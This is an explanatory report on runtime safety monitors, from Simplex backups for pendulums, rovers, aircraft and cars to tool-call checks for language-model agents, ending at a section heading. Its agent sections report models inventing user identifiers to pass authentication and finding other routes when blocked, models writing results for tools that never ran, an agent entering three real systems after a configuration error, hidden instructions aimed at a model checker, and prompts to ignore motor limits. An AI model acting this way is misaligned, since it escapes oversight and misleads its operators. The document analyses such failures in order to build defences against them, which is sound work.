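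Khlaaf discusses safety methods in general, not monitors. A monitor avoids much of the verification problem because engineers verify the monitor instead of the network. The problem of quantifying failures remains because the overall risk depends on how often the backup has to take over, as it does with an upgraded controller.

McDermid and colleagues hold that the established principles still apply but need supplementing. They divide an autonomous machine's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For example, a barometer senses air pressure, and a computer derives the altitude from it after correcting for temperature and weather. A machine can use learning to interpret its sensor data or to decide what to do. The case for a simple safeguard is much stronger when learning is used only for deciding.

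### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested a small neural network, trained in simulation, that controlled a motor to balance a rod upright on the end of a moving arm. The rod falls quickly without constant correction. Encoders measured the angles of the rod and the arm, so the monitor could calculate how close the rod was to falling without using anything from the network.

The monitor used an ellipsoid of recoverable states, as in the cart example. The backup, a standard linear controller, took over when the calculated value V reached 1 and returned control to the network only when V fell below 0.1. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time, much as a watchdog timer does. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond deadline. When someone pushed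 the rod hard, the network's commands drove it further from balance, and the backup recovered it.

To guarantee safety, the monitor has to predict the rod's state one step ahead, but Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out to save computing time. They argued that their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and reported that the omission never caused a problem in extensive experiments. They also sampled states along the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the backup failed. This is good evidence that the system works, but not the proof that usually justifies a Simplex design.

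The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course. It measured distances with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, and a neural network turned three of these distances into speed and steering commands. The monitor read the same distances and defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

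The researchers drove the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (100 milliseconds). They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the zones slowed it down and it finished the course without a collision.

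These results support the premise about measurement, but they also show how a safeguard can come to depend on the controller. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so full-sized side zones would have caused many needless stops. The researchers made them smaller, reasoning that the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second was slow enough. A faster network would need new side zones, even though the monitor takes no information from inside the network.

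The network and the monitor were also not fully separate. Both ran on one chip, which a hypervisor program divided into two isolated virtual computers. A crash or intrusion on the network's side should not reach the monitor, but a failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor could disable both. On the rover, the protected side ran a reduced version of Linux and a widely used robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This software is far too long to verify completely.

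### Retraining the network after a takeover

In early Simplex systems, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the network while the backup is in control, so that the network is less likely to repeat its mistake. The monitor blocks any action that would take the system out of the recoverable set, and the software records that action with a large penalty. The network keeps proposing actions while the backup is in control. A simulation predicts the result of each one, and these results are used to train the network.

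One test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes that slow it at 1.6 metres per second squared. At full speed it needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. With a 0.2-metre safety margin and another 0.01 metres for objects that protrude between the sensor beams, the backup must take over before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching.

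The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then ran the network without any safeguard from 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an action the backup could not have recovered from | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The retraining helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training did. But the retrained network still had eight dangerous runs in 1,000, which is far too many for a machine that could hurt someone, so it needs its monitor as much as before.

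Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The premise about reaching a safe state is the difficult one to meet here, because the pump cannot undo an overdose. The backup can only switch the pump off, so it must do so before the body contains enough insulin to lower blood sugar dangerously. They deliberately used an undertrained network, and the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. These results relied on a mathematical model of the patient. If a real patient responded to insulin more strongly than the model predicts, the backup could switch the pump off too late.

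How training handles blocked actions matters a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers trained some networks on the safe actions that replaced the blocked ones, and others on the blocked actions themselves with a penalty attached. In 1,000 tests, every run with the first kind of network ended in an unrecoverable action, while the second kind produced none. A network that is never penalized for a bad action may keep proposing it, and the backup then has to intervene constantly.

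Penalising takeovers could also undermine the assumption that the learned part does not act against its safeguard, because training rewards the network for avoiding takeovers by any means available. The rover's network could avoid them only by staying away from obstacles, since it could not change the sensors or the monitor. If a learned system could change either, the same penalty might reward it for doing so.

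### A backup that nobody has verified

A provably safe backup can be hard to build, especially for a group of fast machines that could collide with each other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by checking every plan before the machine commits to it:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
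2. The backup extends this command into a complete plan that should end in a permanently safe condition, such as a parked car or aircraft flying away from each other.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the last stored plan instead.

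The machine starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers are neural networks that make mistakes.

In simulation, groups of F-16s started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When three aircraft used only these networks, two passed within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the plan checks, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, the three came no closer than 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming no closer than 1,500.5 feet, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

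The extra checking also reduced needless interventions. With four aircraft, the original networks were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which required long detours. With the checks, the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet and flew much straighter paths.

The proof relies on the simulation being accurate rather than on the backup being correct. If the real aircraft turn more slowly than the simulated ones, a plan that passed the check may be unsafe. Mehmood and colleagues point out that conventional control design also assumes an accurate model. In a separate test with ground robots, they allowed for sensor noise and disturbances, and the calculation still took about two milliseconds.

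Computing time could be a problem for aircraft. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop had to handle 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without faster or parallel computers, a real system would keep falling back on stored plans.

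### Learned agents flying a real fighter

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA made 21 test flights with learned agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to behave like other aircraft. These included the first simulated dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

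Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the agents off. The agents had to follow the same training rules as human pilots. The aircraft also had automatic trips from its earlier work as a flying simulator. These disconnect an experimental controller and return control to the safety pilot when the aircraft nears a limit. The limits apply to quantities that ordinary instruments can measure, including speed, altitude and acceleration.

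DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agents during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the agents, but it also means the dogfights hardly tested the safeguards. The arrangement also depended on having trained pilots on board, which a combat drone would not have.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits its designers gave it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. They inserted faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. The car could obey such a command without coming near a collision.

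| Safeguard | Faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| monitor for the mission's present state | 41% | 44% |
| monitor that predicts the mission's future | 59% | 73% |

The driving-safety monitor worked as designed, but none of its limits concerned the mission. The monitor of the present state detected many faults but did not increase the number of missions completed compared with having no safeguard, because it often acted only after the mission had become hard to save.

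Tsai and Hariri chose both the faults and the rules that the better monitor checks, so its score measures how well it catches problems its designers had anticipated. Most of the commands also came from a rule-based planner, and only a small trial used a learned one. Neither limitation affects the finding about the driving-safety monitor, which shows that a machine can stay within every physical limit and still do something its owner would consider a serious failure.

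### Taxiing with a camera

A neural network can estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and other instruments can measure it too. In the Collins Aerospace demonstration, a network used images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate.

Three monitors separately estimated the same distance. One used satellite navigation, one used conventional image processing to find the painted centreline, and one added up acceleration measurements. Software continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence and predicted where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped. Depending on the result, the aircraft continued normally, slowed or halted.

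Slowing is an important alternative to stopping because an aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard to others. At lower speed the aircraft needs less distance to stop, and both the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates. The engineers tested the system at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and at noon with one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates for missed or false trips, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

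The monitors vary in how independent they are of the network. Glare on the camera could mislead both the network and the conventional image processing, but it would not affect satellite navigation or acceleration sensors. Using several kinds of measurement therefore helped guard against errors shared with the network, as well as keeping a monitor available when one failed.

### When only a network can find the hazard

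No satellite signal gives a pedestrian's position. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its monitor applies the brakes if a pedestrian is within 13.3 metres. If the distance comes from a neural network that misses the pedestrian and reports the nearest obstacle as a parked van 80 metres away, the monitor does not apply the brakes. The car hits the pedestrian even though the monitor's calculation is correct and the brakes work.

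If the network misses the pedestrian, the monitor has a 100% chance of failing too, so it is not an independent safeguard against that error. Proving the monitor's program correct does not change this. Zheng and colleagues, who favour giving monitors an explicit model of the objects around a machine, acknowledge that perception errors inevitably carry over into that model. They want the perception system to report its uncertainty, and to answer "unknown" in conditions it was not built for, so that other components do not use its guesses as facts.

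In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

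### Unfamiliar inputs and restricted conditions

One response is to detect when the network's input is unlike its training data. Cofer lists several ways to do this, including checks on the input image and on patterns of activity inside the network. In the taxiing system, such a check helped determine when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting, while the other monitors were used to keep it on the runway.

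A check for unfamiliar inputs would be a poor safeguard on its own, because networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. Suppose 60 of a network's 100 missed pedestrians are in unfamiliar scenes and 40 in familiar ones. A check that flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes would catch 57 of the misses but few of the other 43. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of familiar images, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average with a camera taking ten images a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but take time the car may need to brake.

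Developers can also restrict where and when the machine operates. Khlaaf recommends assessing AI systems within a defined operational domain, a practice that comes from automated driving. A system that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in heavy rain. The restriction makes testing more manageable and gives engineers limits they can enforce. Satellite positioning can confirm that a car is on an approved road, and a speed limit can be enforced without a neural network. But this approach has the same weakness as the monitor when the car needs perception to recognise that it has left its domain, for instance because a police officer is directing traffic around an accident.

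The University of York's guidance, as McDermid and colleagues present it, requires a plan for when a machine operates outside its intended conditions, because it is unrealistic to assume that this will never happen. Handing control to a person at that point may be impractical or unethical. Developers must also define the intended conditions, identify dangerous scenarios within them, such as a sudden rainstorm, and specify what the machine should do in each.

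For a learned component, the guidance calls for specific performance and robustness requirements and for evidence that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It distinguishes two analyses. The first traces how sensor limits and network errors could make the machine misperceive its surroundings. The second looks for decisions that would be dangerous even if the machine perceived its surroundings perfectly. A safeguard like the rover's speed zones addresses bad decisions, but only the first analysis would reveal that a pedestrian monitor relies on the network it is supposed to check.

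### A simpler second way to see

The strongest response is to give the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. The rover's monitor used only lidar because camera images depend on lighting and give less accurate distances. A car's monitor can do the same if its task is simpler than the network's. The network may have to classify an object as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a road sign, while the monitor only has to detect that something solid is in the way.

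Perception Simplex, an architecture from a group that includes Lui Sha, uses a conventional lidar program whose behaviour engineers can analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. An obstacle 0.7 metres tall is then certain to be detected from 50 metres away. If the lidar scans twice a second and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed v satisfies:

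0.5v + v² ÷ 10 = 50

This gives a safe speed of 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. For an obstacle 0.4 metres tall, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 43 kilometres an hour. Engineers can therefore calculate how much more slowly a car must drive for the guarantee to cover low obstacles.

The other drawback of Perception Simplex is needless braking. The lidar program cannot distinguish an obstacle in the car's lane from one beside it, and the system can respond only with a full stop, so a row of parked cars could bring traffic to a halt.

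### Letting the monitor use the network's output

Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce this braking by giving the monitor one piece of learned information, the position of the lane markings. If an obstacle is in the car's lane, the car brakes fully. If it is in the next lane, the car only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further away. The monitor can also alert the driving software to an obstacle that the software missed, which gives the software a chance to plan a safe route before the car brakes.

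Safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from using unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues derive an exception, which applies only if errors cannot pass between the output and the function being checked. For example, a monitor checking an obstacle detector may use lane detection results, since the detector does not use them. It may not use the output of an image-processing step that feeds the detector, because a fault in that step could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

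The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each situation. They made the driving network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
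| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither protected car completed the route with the obstacle in its lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, the monitor warned a planning program about the obstacle, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

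Ten runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 26%. The case for safety rests mainly on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But engineers can test brakes far more completely than they can test a neural network.

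The condition for using an output is also weaker than statistical independence. It rules out errors passing between lane detection and obstacle detection, but errors in both may still have a common cause. In the experiment, a single learned model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so low sun or an unusual road surface could make it misplace the lane and miss the obstacle at the same time.

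The paper's formulas show how much that could increase the risk. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car behave dangerously, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. When lane and obstacle detection are both wrong, the chance of dangerous behaviour is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. If the three values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with the network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the increase between the two Simplex designs marginal, which is true only if lane errors seldom mislead the monitor.

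Both systems also assume that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still holds if an obstacle is moving away from the car, so it could apply on a motorway where barriers keep out oncoming traffic. It does not cover someone who walks into the road, as the woman in Tempe did.

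## Limits on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service, that it uses to carry out multi-step tasks. A car's monitor can calculate from speed and distance whether the brakes can still prevent a collision. For an agent, the equivalent of speed and distance would include the state of every file, message and account it can reach, and there is no known measure of how close that state is to harm.

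*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to free disk space for a database. The agent finds a backup folder named "active", takes the name to mean that backups are still being compiled there, and deletes the contents, which are the only live restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. Almost the same command would safely clear a folder of old logs.

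To define a recoverable set, engineers need to know the limits and predict where each command leads. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, and that some safety properties depend on information that arrives only later in the task. Engineers therefore cannot calculate a safe envelope for an agent with broad powers the way they can for a car, but they can still set limits on particular tools.

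### A check between the agent and its tools

The closest counterpart to a monitor is a fixed check, written in ordinary code, between the agent and its tools. It allows an action, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) presents an agent system designed so that the model only proposes actions and the host program authorises them. Jin does not claim a formal safety guarantee.

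Such a check works like an interlock. The action cannot start until the check finishes, so a slow check delays the agent but does not use up the time to harm.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes an agent that repairs computer systems. It may make a repair only if someone has approved it and the agent has recently saved a copy of the system. One tool call then goes through these steps:

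1. The model writes a request that names the repair tool and the server.
2. A wrapper around the tool intercepts the request and holds it before the tool runs.
3. The wrapper gives the check the facts it needs, which are the approval record and the time of the last saved copy. The approval has to come from a trusted record, because a model's statement that someone approved the repair is not evidence that anyone did.
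4. The check permits the request, rejects it, or fails to reach a verdict. If there is no verdict, a "fail-closed" system blocks the request and a "fail-open" system lets it through.
5. The wrapper runs the tool or refuses, and records the outcome.

Ferrando proves that this arrangement prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold. Every action must pass through the check, the system must check and carry out actions one at a time, the check must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection or failure must reliably block the action. The proof resembles the one for a recoverable set. The system starts safe, a permitted action keeps it safe, and a blocked action changes nothing.

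The condition about one action at a time is easy to break. Suppose an agent with a total spending limit of £1,000 has spent £600 and requests two payments of £300 at once. If the check adds each request separately to the £600 already spent, both pass and the total reaches £1,200.

The hardest condition to meet is that the check rejects every unsafe action. A check can only distinguish cases that differ in the data it receives. If the wrapper removes a report's destination for privacy, no rule can distinguish a report to a colleague from one to a stranger.

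### Motor limits at a synchrotron

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a synchrotron that produces intense X-rays for experiments. The agent mainly processes detector data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam, and a wrong move could damage that equipment.

The server that controls the motors runs five checks before it sends any command:

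- The target position is within the motor's set limits.
- The limit switches, which detect the end of the motor's travel, allow the move.
- The move covers no more than half of the motor's travel.
- The speed is within its bounds.
- A continuous movement does not last too long.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke dangerous commands, such as an instruction to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each scenario with four models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a simulated motor controller. With the checks in place, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the models had the safety rules only as written instructions, 15 of the 200 did. Nine of these commands were oversized moves and four were for positions out of range.

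The checks are not random, and they treat the same command the same way whichever model sends it. Tripathi and colleagues note that the result of 0 in 200 can be reproduced with no language model connected. The trials therefore test one short program, and they don't support the conclusion that 200 independent random samples would, which is that the failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The program itself is stronger evidence, because an engineer can read its five comparisons and confirm that no command outside the limits gets through. Neither the trials nor the code shows that the limits are right for the real motors.

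This works because the limits apply to position and speed, which the controller can measure without relying on the model. The checks run in separate code, and refusing a move leaves the motor where it is. The model can reach the motors only through the server. The premises that held for the fenced robot arm also hold here, even though a language model chooses the commands.

Besides physical quantities, APEXA checks whether a tool ran. When the researchers asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a full report, with a table of results and file sizes, for commands that had never run. The system now withholds results if the model's answer contains a tool request but no tool ran. Like a watchdog timer, this check detects missing work more easily than wrong work. Tripathi and colleagues point out that a fitting program can run, report success and return almost the same value it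 started with.

### Rules about order and meaning

Many rules for agents depend on what happened earlier. An airline's agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, express this as a logical rule:

for every cancellation, there is an earlier check on the same booking that found no flights flown

A check that sees only the cancellation request cannot apply this rule, because the evidence is in an earlier call.

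Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, enforce rules of this kind for "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that people add to an agent. Skills often come with written rules, but usually nothing makes the agent follow them. VIGIL works in four steps:

1. It records each tool call as an event, with the action, its named inputs, whether it succeeded and part of its output.
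2. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language. A statement may say, for example, that an action must never happen, that it may happen only after another, or that another must follow it.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, compares each rule with the recorded events and the call about to run.
4. If they conflict, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event that broke the rule.

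In one recorded run, an agent was finding moving objects in video from a car. It estimated how the camera had moved, then used that estimate to pick out the objects. The rules required the estimate to be validated before anything used it, but the agent validated only the final output, which passed its format check. Each call looked normal by itself. VIGIL identified the step that used the estimate as the violation because the record contained no earlier validation of it.

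The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. They compared it with two systems that examine one action at a time, AgentSpec and Progent, and with a language model that read the whole run and gave a verdict.

| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec (rules triggered by an action) | 34 | 12 |
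| Progent (list of permitted calls) | 40 | 47 |
| language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations (95.8% recall), and 69 of its 77 alarms were correct (89.6% precision). On another set of tests, where most violations were visible in a single call, all four checkers caught at least 95% of the violations. VIGIL's advantage therefore comes from the rules about order and shared values.

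VIGIL's errors had two main causes. It missed some violations because they took place inside a script, where it could not observe the separate steps. In one case, a script created an archive without encrypting it and then deleted the original file, although the rules required a check between the two steps. VIGIL also raised false alarms because the model made mistakes in translating the rules. One rule applied to bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single appointment.

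Precision also depends on how common violations are. In the test, almost half of the runs broke a rule. If only 100 of 10,000 runs did, VIGIL would catch about 96 of them at the same error rates, but it would also flag 990 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

### Is a 4.2% miss rate like a shutdown system's?

VIGIL missed three of 72 violations (4.2%). A shutdown system's failure rate is not the same measure as this miss rate, but a system that failed on 4.2% of demands would fall within SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which allows failure on 1% to 10% of demands.

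A shutdown system's failure probability is an average over random hardware faults, which regular tests can find. VIGIL's misses are systematic, like programming errors. If an office's agent uses the archiving script every day, VIGIL will miss that violation each time.

The 72 violations were also not a random sample of what agents do, because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events from the record. The unclear cases they left out may be harder for VIGIL too. Even if the sample were representative, three misses in 72 would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10.4%, which is slightly too high for SIL 1.

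A demand on a shutdown system is a dangerous condition, whereas a violation in VIGIL is a broken written rule. In widely used skills, VIGIL found violations that included exposing a password-like secret and overwriting the formulas in a spreadsheet. VIGIL may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. If a rule requires a later step, such as a check after a file transfer, VIGIL can detect that the step is missing only when the run ends.

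Unlike an overheating reactor, an agent may also keep trying after it is blocked. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when a monitor blocked the direct one. If an agent tries ten routes and the monitor has an independent 4.2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35%.

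Giving the agent a permitted route can reduce such attempts. In Soteria, a model writes a complete plan before the agent uses any tool, and a program checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the check fails, the model revises the plan, up to a fixed number of attempts. A monitor still checks each tool call while the agent works, and if it blocks one, the agent can return to the plan. Soteria resembles the aircraft controllers that always keep a safe plan in store, but its agent can ignore the plan as long as the monitor permits its calls.

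On 207 tasks with four models, no run under Soteria broke a rule, while at most 93% of runs under the other methods complied. The monitor enforces the same rules that determine the score, so perfect compliance shows that it works as designed but does not show that the rules are complete. A more informative result is that Soteria completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

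### How permitted steps can add up to harm

APEXA's motor checks allow a single move of up to half the motor's travel. Two moves of 40% in the same direction would both pass, although together they cover 80%. The position limits would still prevent a collision at the end of the travel. But if the check is meant to give an operator time to notice a large movement, the two moves could defeat its purpose.

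Permissions can combine in a similar way. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of a user who installs a research skill that can only read files and a helper skill that can only use the network. With both installed, the agent could send private files to a stranger. Checking each skill separately would not reveal this risk. An agent with both permissions will not necessarily misuse them. In tests of nine models, responses to the same request ranged from downloading and running a program to refusing almost every time.

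*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a simple proof that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if each is safe alone. This can happen when the result requires two abilities and each agent has only one of them. A developer who approves each agent separately therefore has no guarantee that the combined system is safe.

An agent can also cause harm by repeating an action that is acceptable on its own. Li and colleagues found that a set of NVIDIA skills placed no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting jobs to expensive processors after its evaluations failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem. A limit on the number of jobs would have been easy to enforce.

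### Using a language model as the checker

Ordinary code cannot determine whether deleting a particular folder is a sensible way to free space. A second language model might be able to, if it is given the incident report and the description of the backups. In a system by He and Yu, a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, reviews each proposed change, and some roles can veto it. In tests on infrastructure scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The typical delay was about 1.5 to 4 seconds.

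This is a large improvement, but He and Yu wrote the scenarios themselves and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety results. The models may also make the same errors, so the panel has to include different model families. An attacker who knows that a model will read the proposal can try to get it approved by hiding instructions in the text, which would not work against a check that compares a motor's target with its limit.

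Using one language model to check another gives up simplicity, the main advantage of the Simplex architecture. Engineers can work through every condition in a short monitoring program, but they cannot do this for a language model, so they have to rely on error rates measured in earlier cases, which may differ from the next one.

VIGIL and Soteria use a model to draft rules and ordinary programs to enforce them. A drafting mistake can still cause harm, but a person can inspect the written rule. Soteria's model drafts the rules before the agent starts work, and the researchers compared them with the original policy clause by clause and added what was missing. VIGIL's model writes its rules during a run because they refer to the actions recorded in that run. A person who reviewed them then might still have noticed that the calendar rule lacked the word "bulk".

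*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes starting with a hazard analysis, as safety engineers do for physical machines. Developers would work out how the agent's tools could cause harm, then turn those hazards into requirements that code can enforce at each tool. They would also label data to track where it came from and where it may go. A label barring private data from the network could stop the network helper from sending out what the file reader had read.

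### Narrow permissions and their cost

Developers can also restrict what an agent can do, so that the worst possible outcome is easy to state. Suppose a customer-service agent issues refunds through a service that allows at most 20 refunds a day, each of up to £50. The company can then lose at most £1,000 a day through refunds, whatever the model writes. The service can enforce both limits without checking whether any refund is deserved.

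Network isolation can stop an agent that reads private files from sending them to a stranger, provided that none of its other tools can pass data out. Similarly, an agent that cleans up disks could have a login that cannot delete restore points. Both limits restrict access, which a computer can check without settling the harder question of what the agent meant to do.

These limits also remove some of the agent's useful abilities. A customer who is owed £80 has to wait for a member of staff, and an isolated agent cannot look up a software manual online. In VIGIL's tests, Progent's list of permitted calls flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs, because the list rarely included every safe command and file.

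Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for an agent that can write and run any program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is dangerous, a checker would have to determine whether the first program finishes, and no method can do that for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a checker can determine this in principle, but the calculation may take too long to be practical.

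The proof rules out only a check that blocks all dangerous programs and also permits all safe ones. A check can still refuse any program that it cannot show to be safe, just as the motor server refuses every command outside its limits. Developers who want a firm limit therefore have to accept some false trips, in which the check refuses a safe program.

Operators can keep agents more useful by matching each restriction to the damage an action could do. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds such controls, says that requiring a person to approve every action on a live system makes agents nearly useless during an emergency. He recommends letting agents read approved data freely, checking reversible changes more closely, and requiring approval for changes that are irreversible or affect many systems.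 This approach depends on classifying actions correctly, and the backup example shows that deleting files can look like routine maintenance.

The right permissions also change as people find new uses for an agent and developers replace its model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that such changes can leave safeguards too loose to prevent harm or so tight that they block legitimate work. A simple configuration error can also remove a limit. Assaraf cites a cybersecurity test in which such an error gave an agent internet access. The agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped.

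## Stopping a software agent

The agent in Assaraf's example stopped once it recognised its mistake, but operators also need to be able to stop an agent that hasn't recognised one. The fenced robot arm is easy to stop safely, but an agent that moves money or data may have done harm that remains after it stops, and it may find a way around the control meant to stop it.

### Halting halfway

Suppose an agent has to transfer £500 between two accounts. It subtracts the money from the first account, then adds it to the second. If an operator stops the program between these steps, the stop works correctly but loses the money, which has left the first account and not reached the second.

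A data migration can go wrong in the same way on a larger scale. Suppose an agent moves 100,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 1,000, deleting each batch from the old database after copying it. If it halts after 60 batches, 60,000 records are only in the new database and 40,000 are only in the old one. A website that still reads the old database can't find the records of most customers until someone finishes or reverses the migration.

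Databases have a partial remedy called a transaction. The database treats a group of changes as provisional until the program commits them, and discards them all if the program stops first. Within one database, the £500 transfer then happens completely or not at all, so an operator can halt it at any moment. The migration also has a safe state if the agent leaves the old records in place until someone has checked the whole copy.

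Rolling back a transaction cannot undo a sent email or a payment that has reached another bank. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the term "commit point" for the moment after which a tool can no longer take back its action by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. After that, the operator can only compensate for the action, for instance with a refund, and no similar remedy exists when a confidential file has been sent to a stranger.

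Ending the agent's program also does not stop work it has already sent to other computers, such as a job submitted to a computing cluster. The operator therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started elsewhere and a way to cancel each item.

An immediate halt is sometimes the wrong choice, as for a spacecraft in the middle of an orbit-entry burn. If a software agent is partway through a five-second batch, letting it finish will usually leave less to repair. But if the agent is deleting the wrong records, five seconds is too long, so the operator needs both an immediate stop and one that lets the current batch finish.

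### When a paused agent keeps acting

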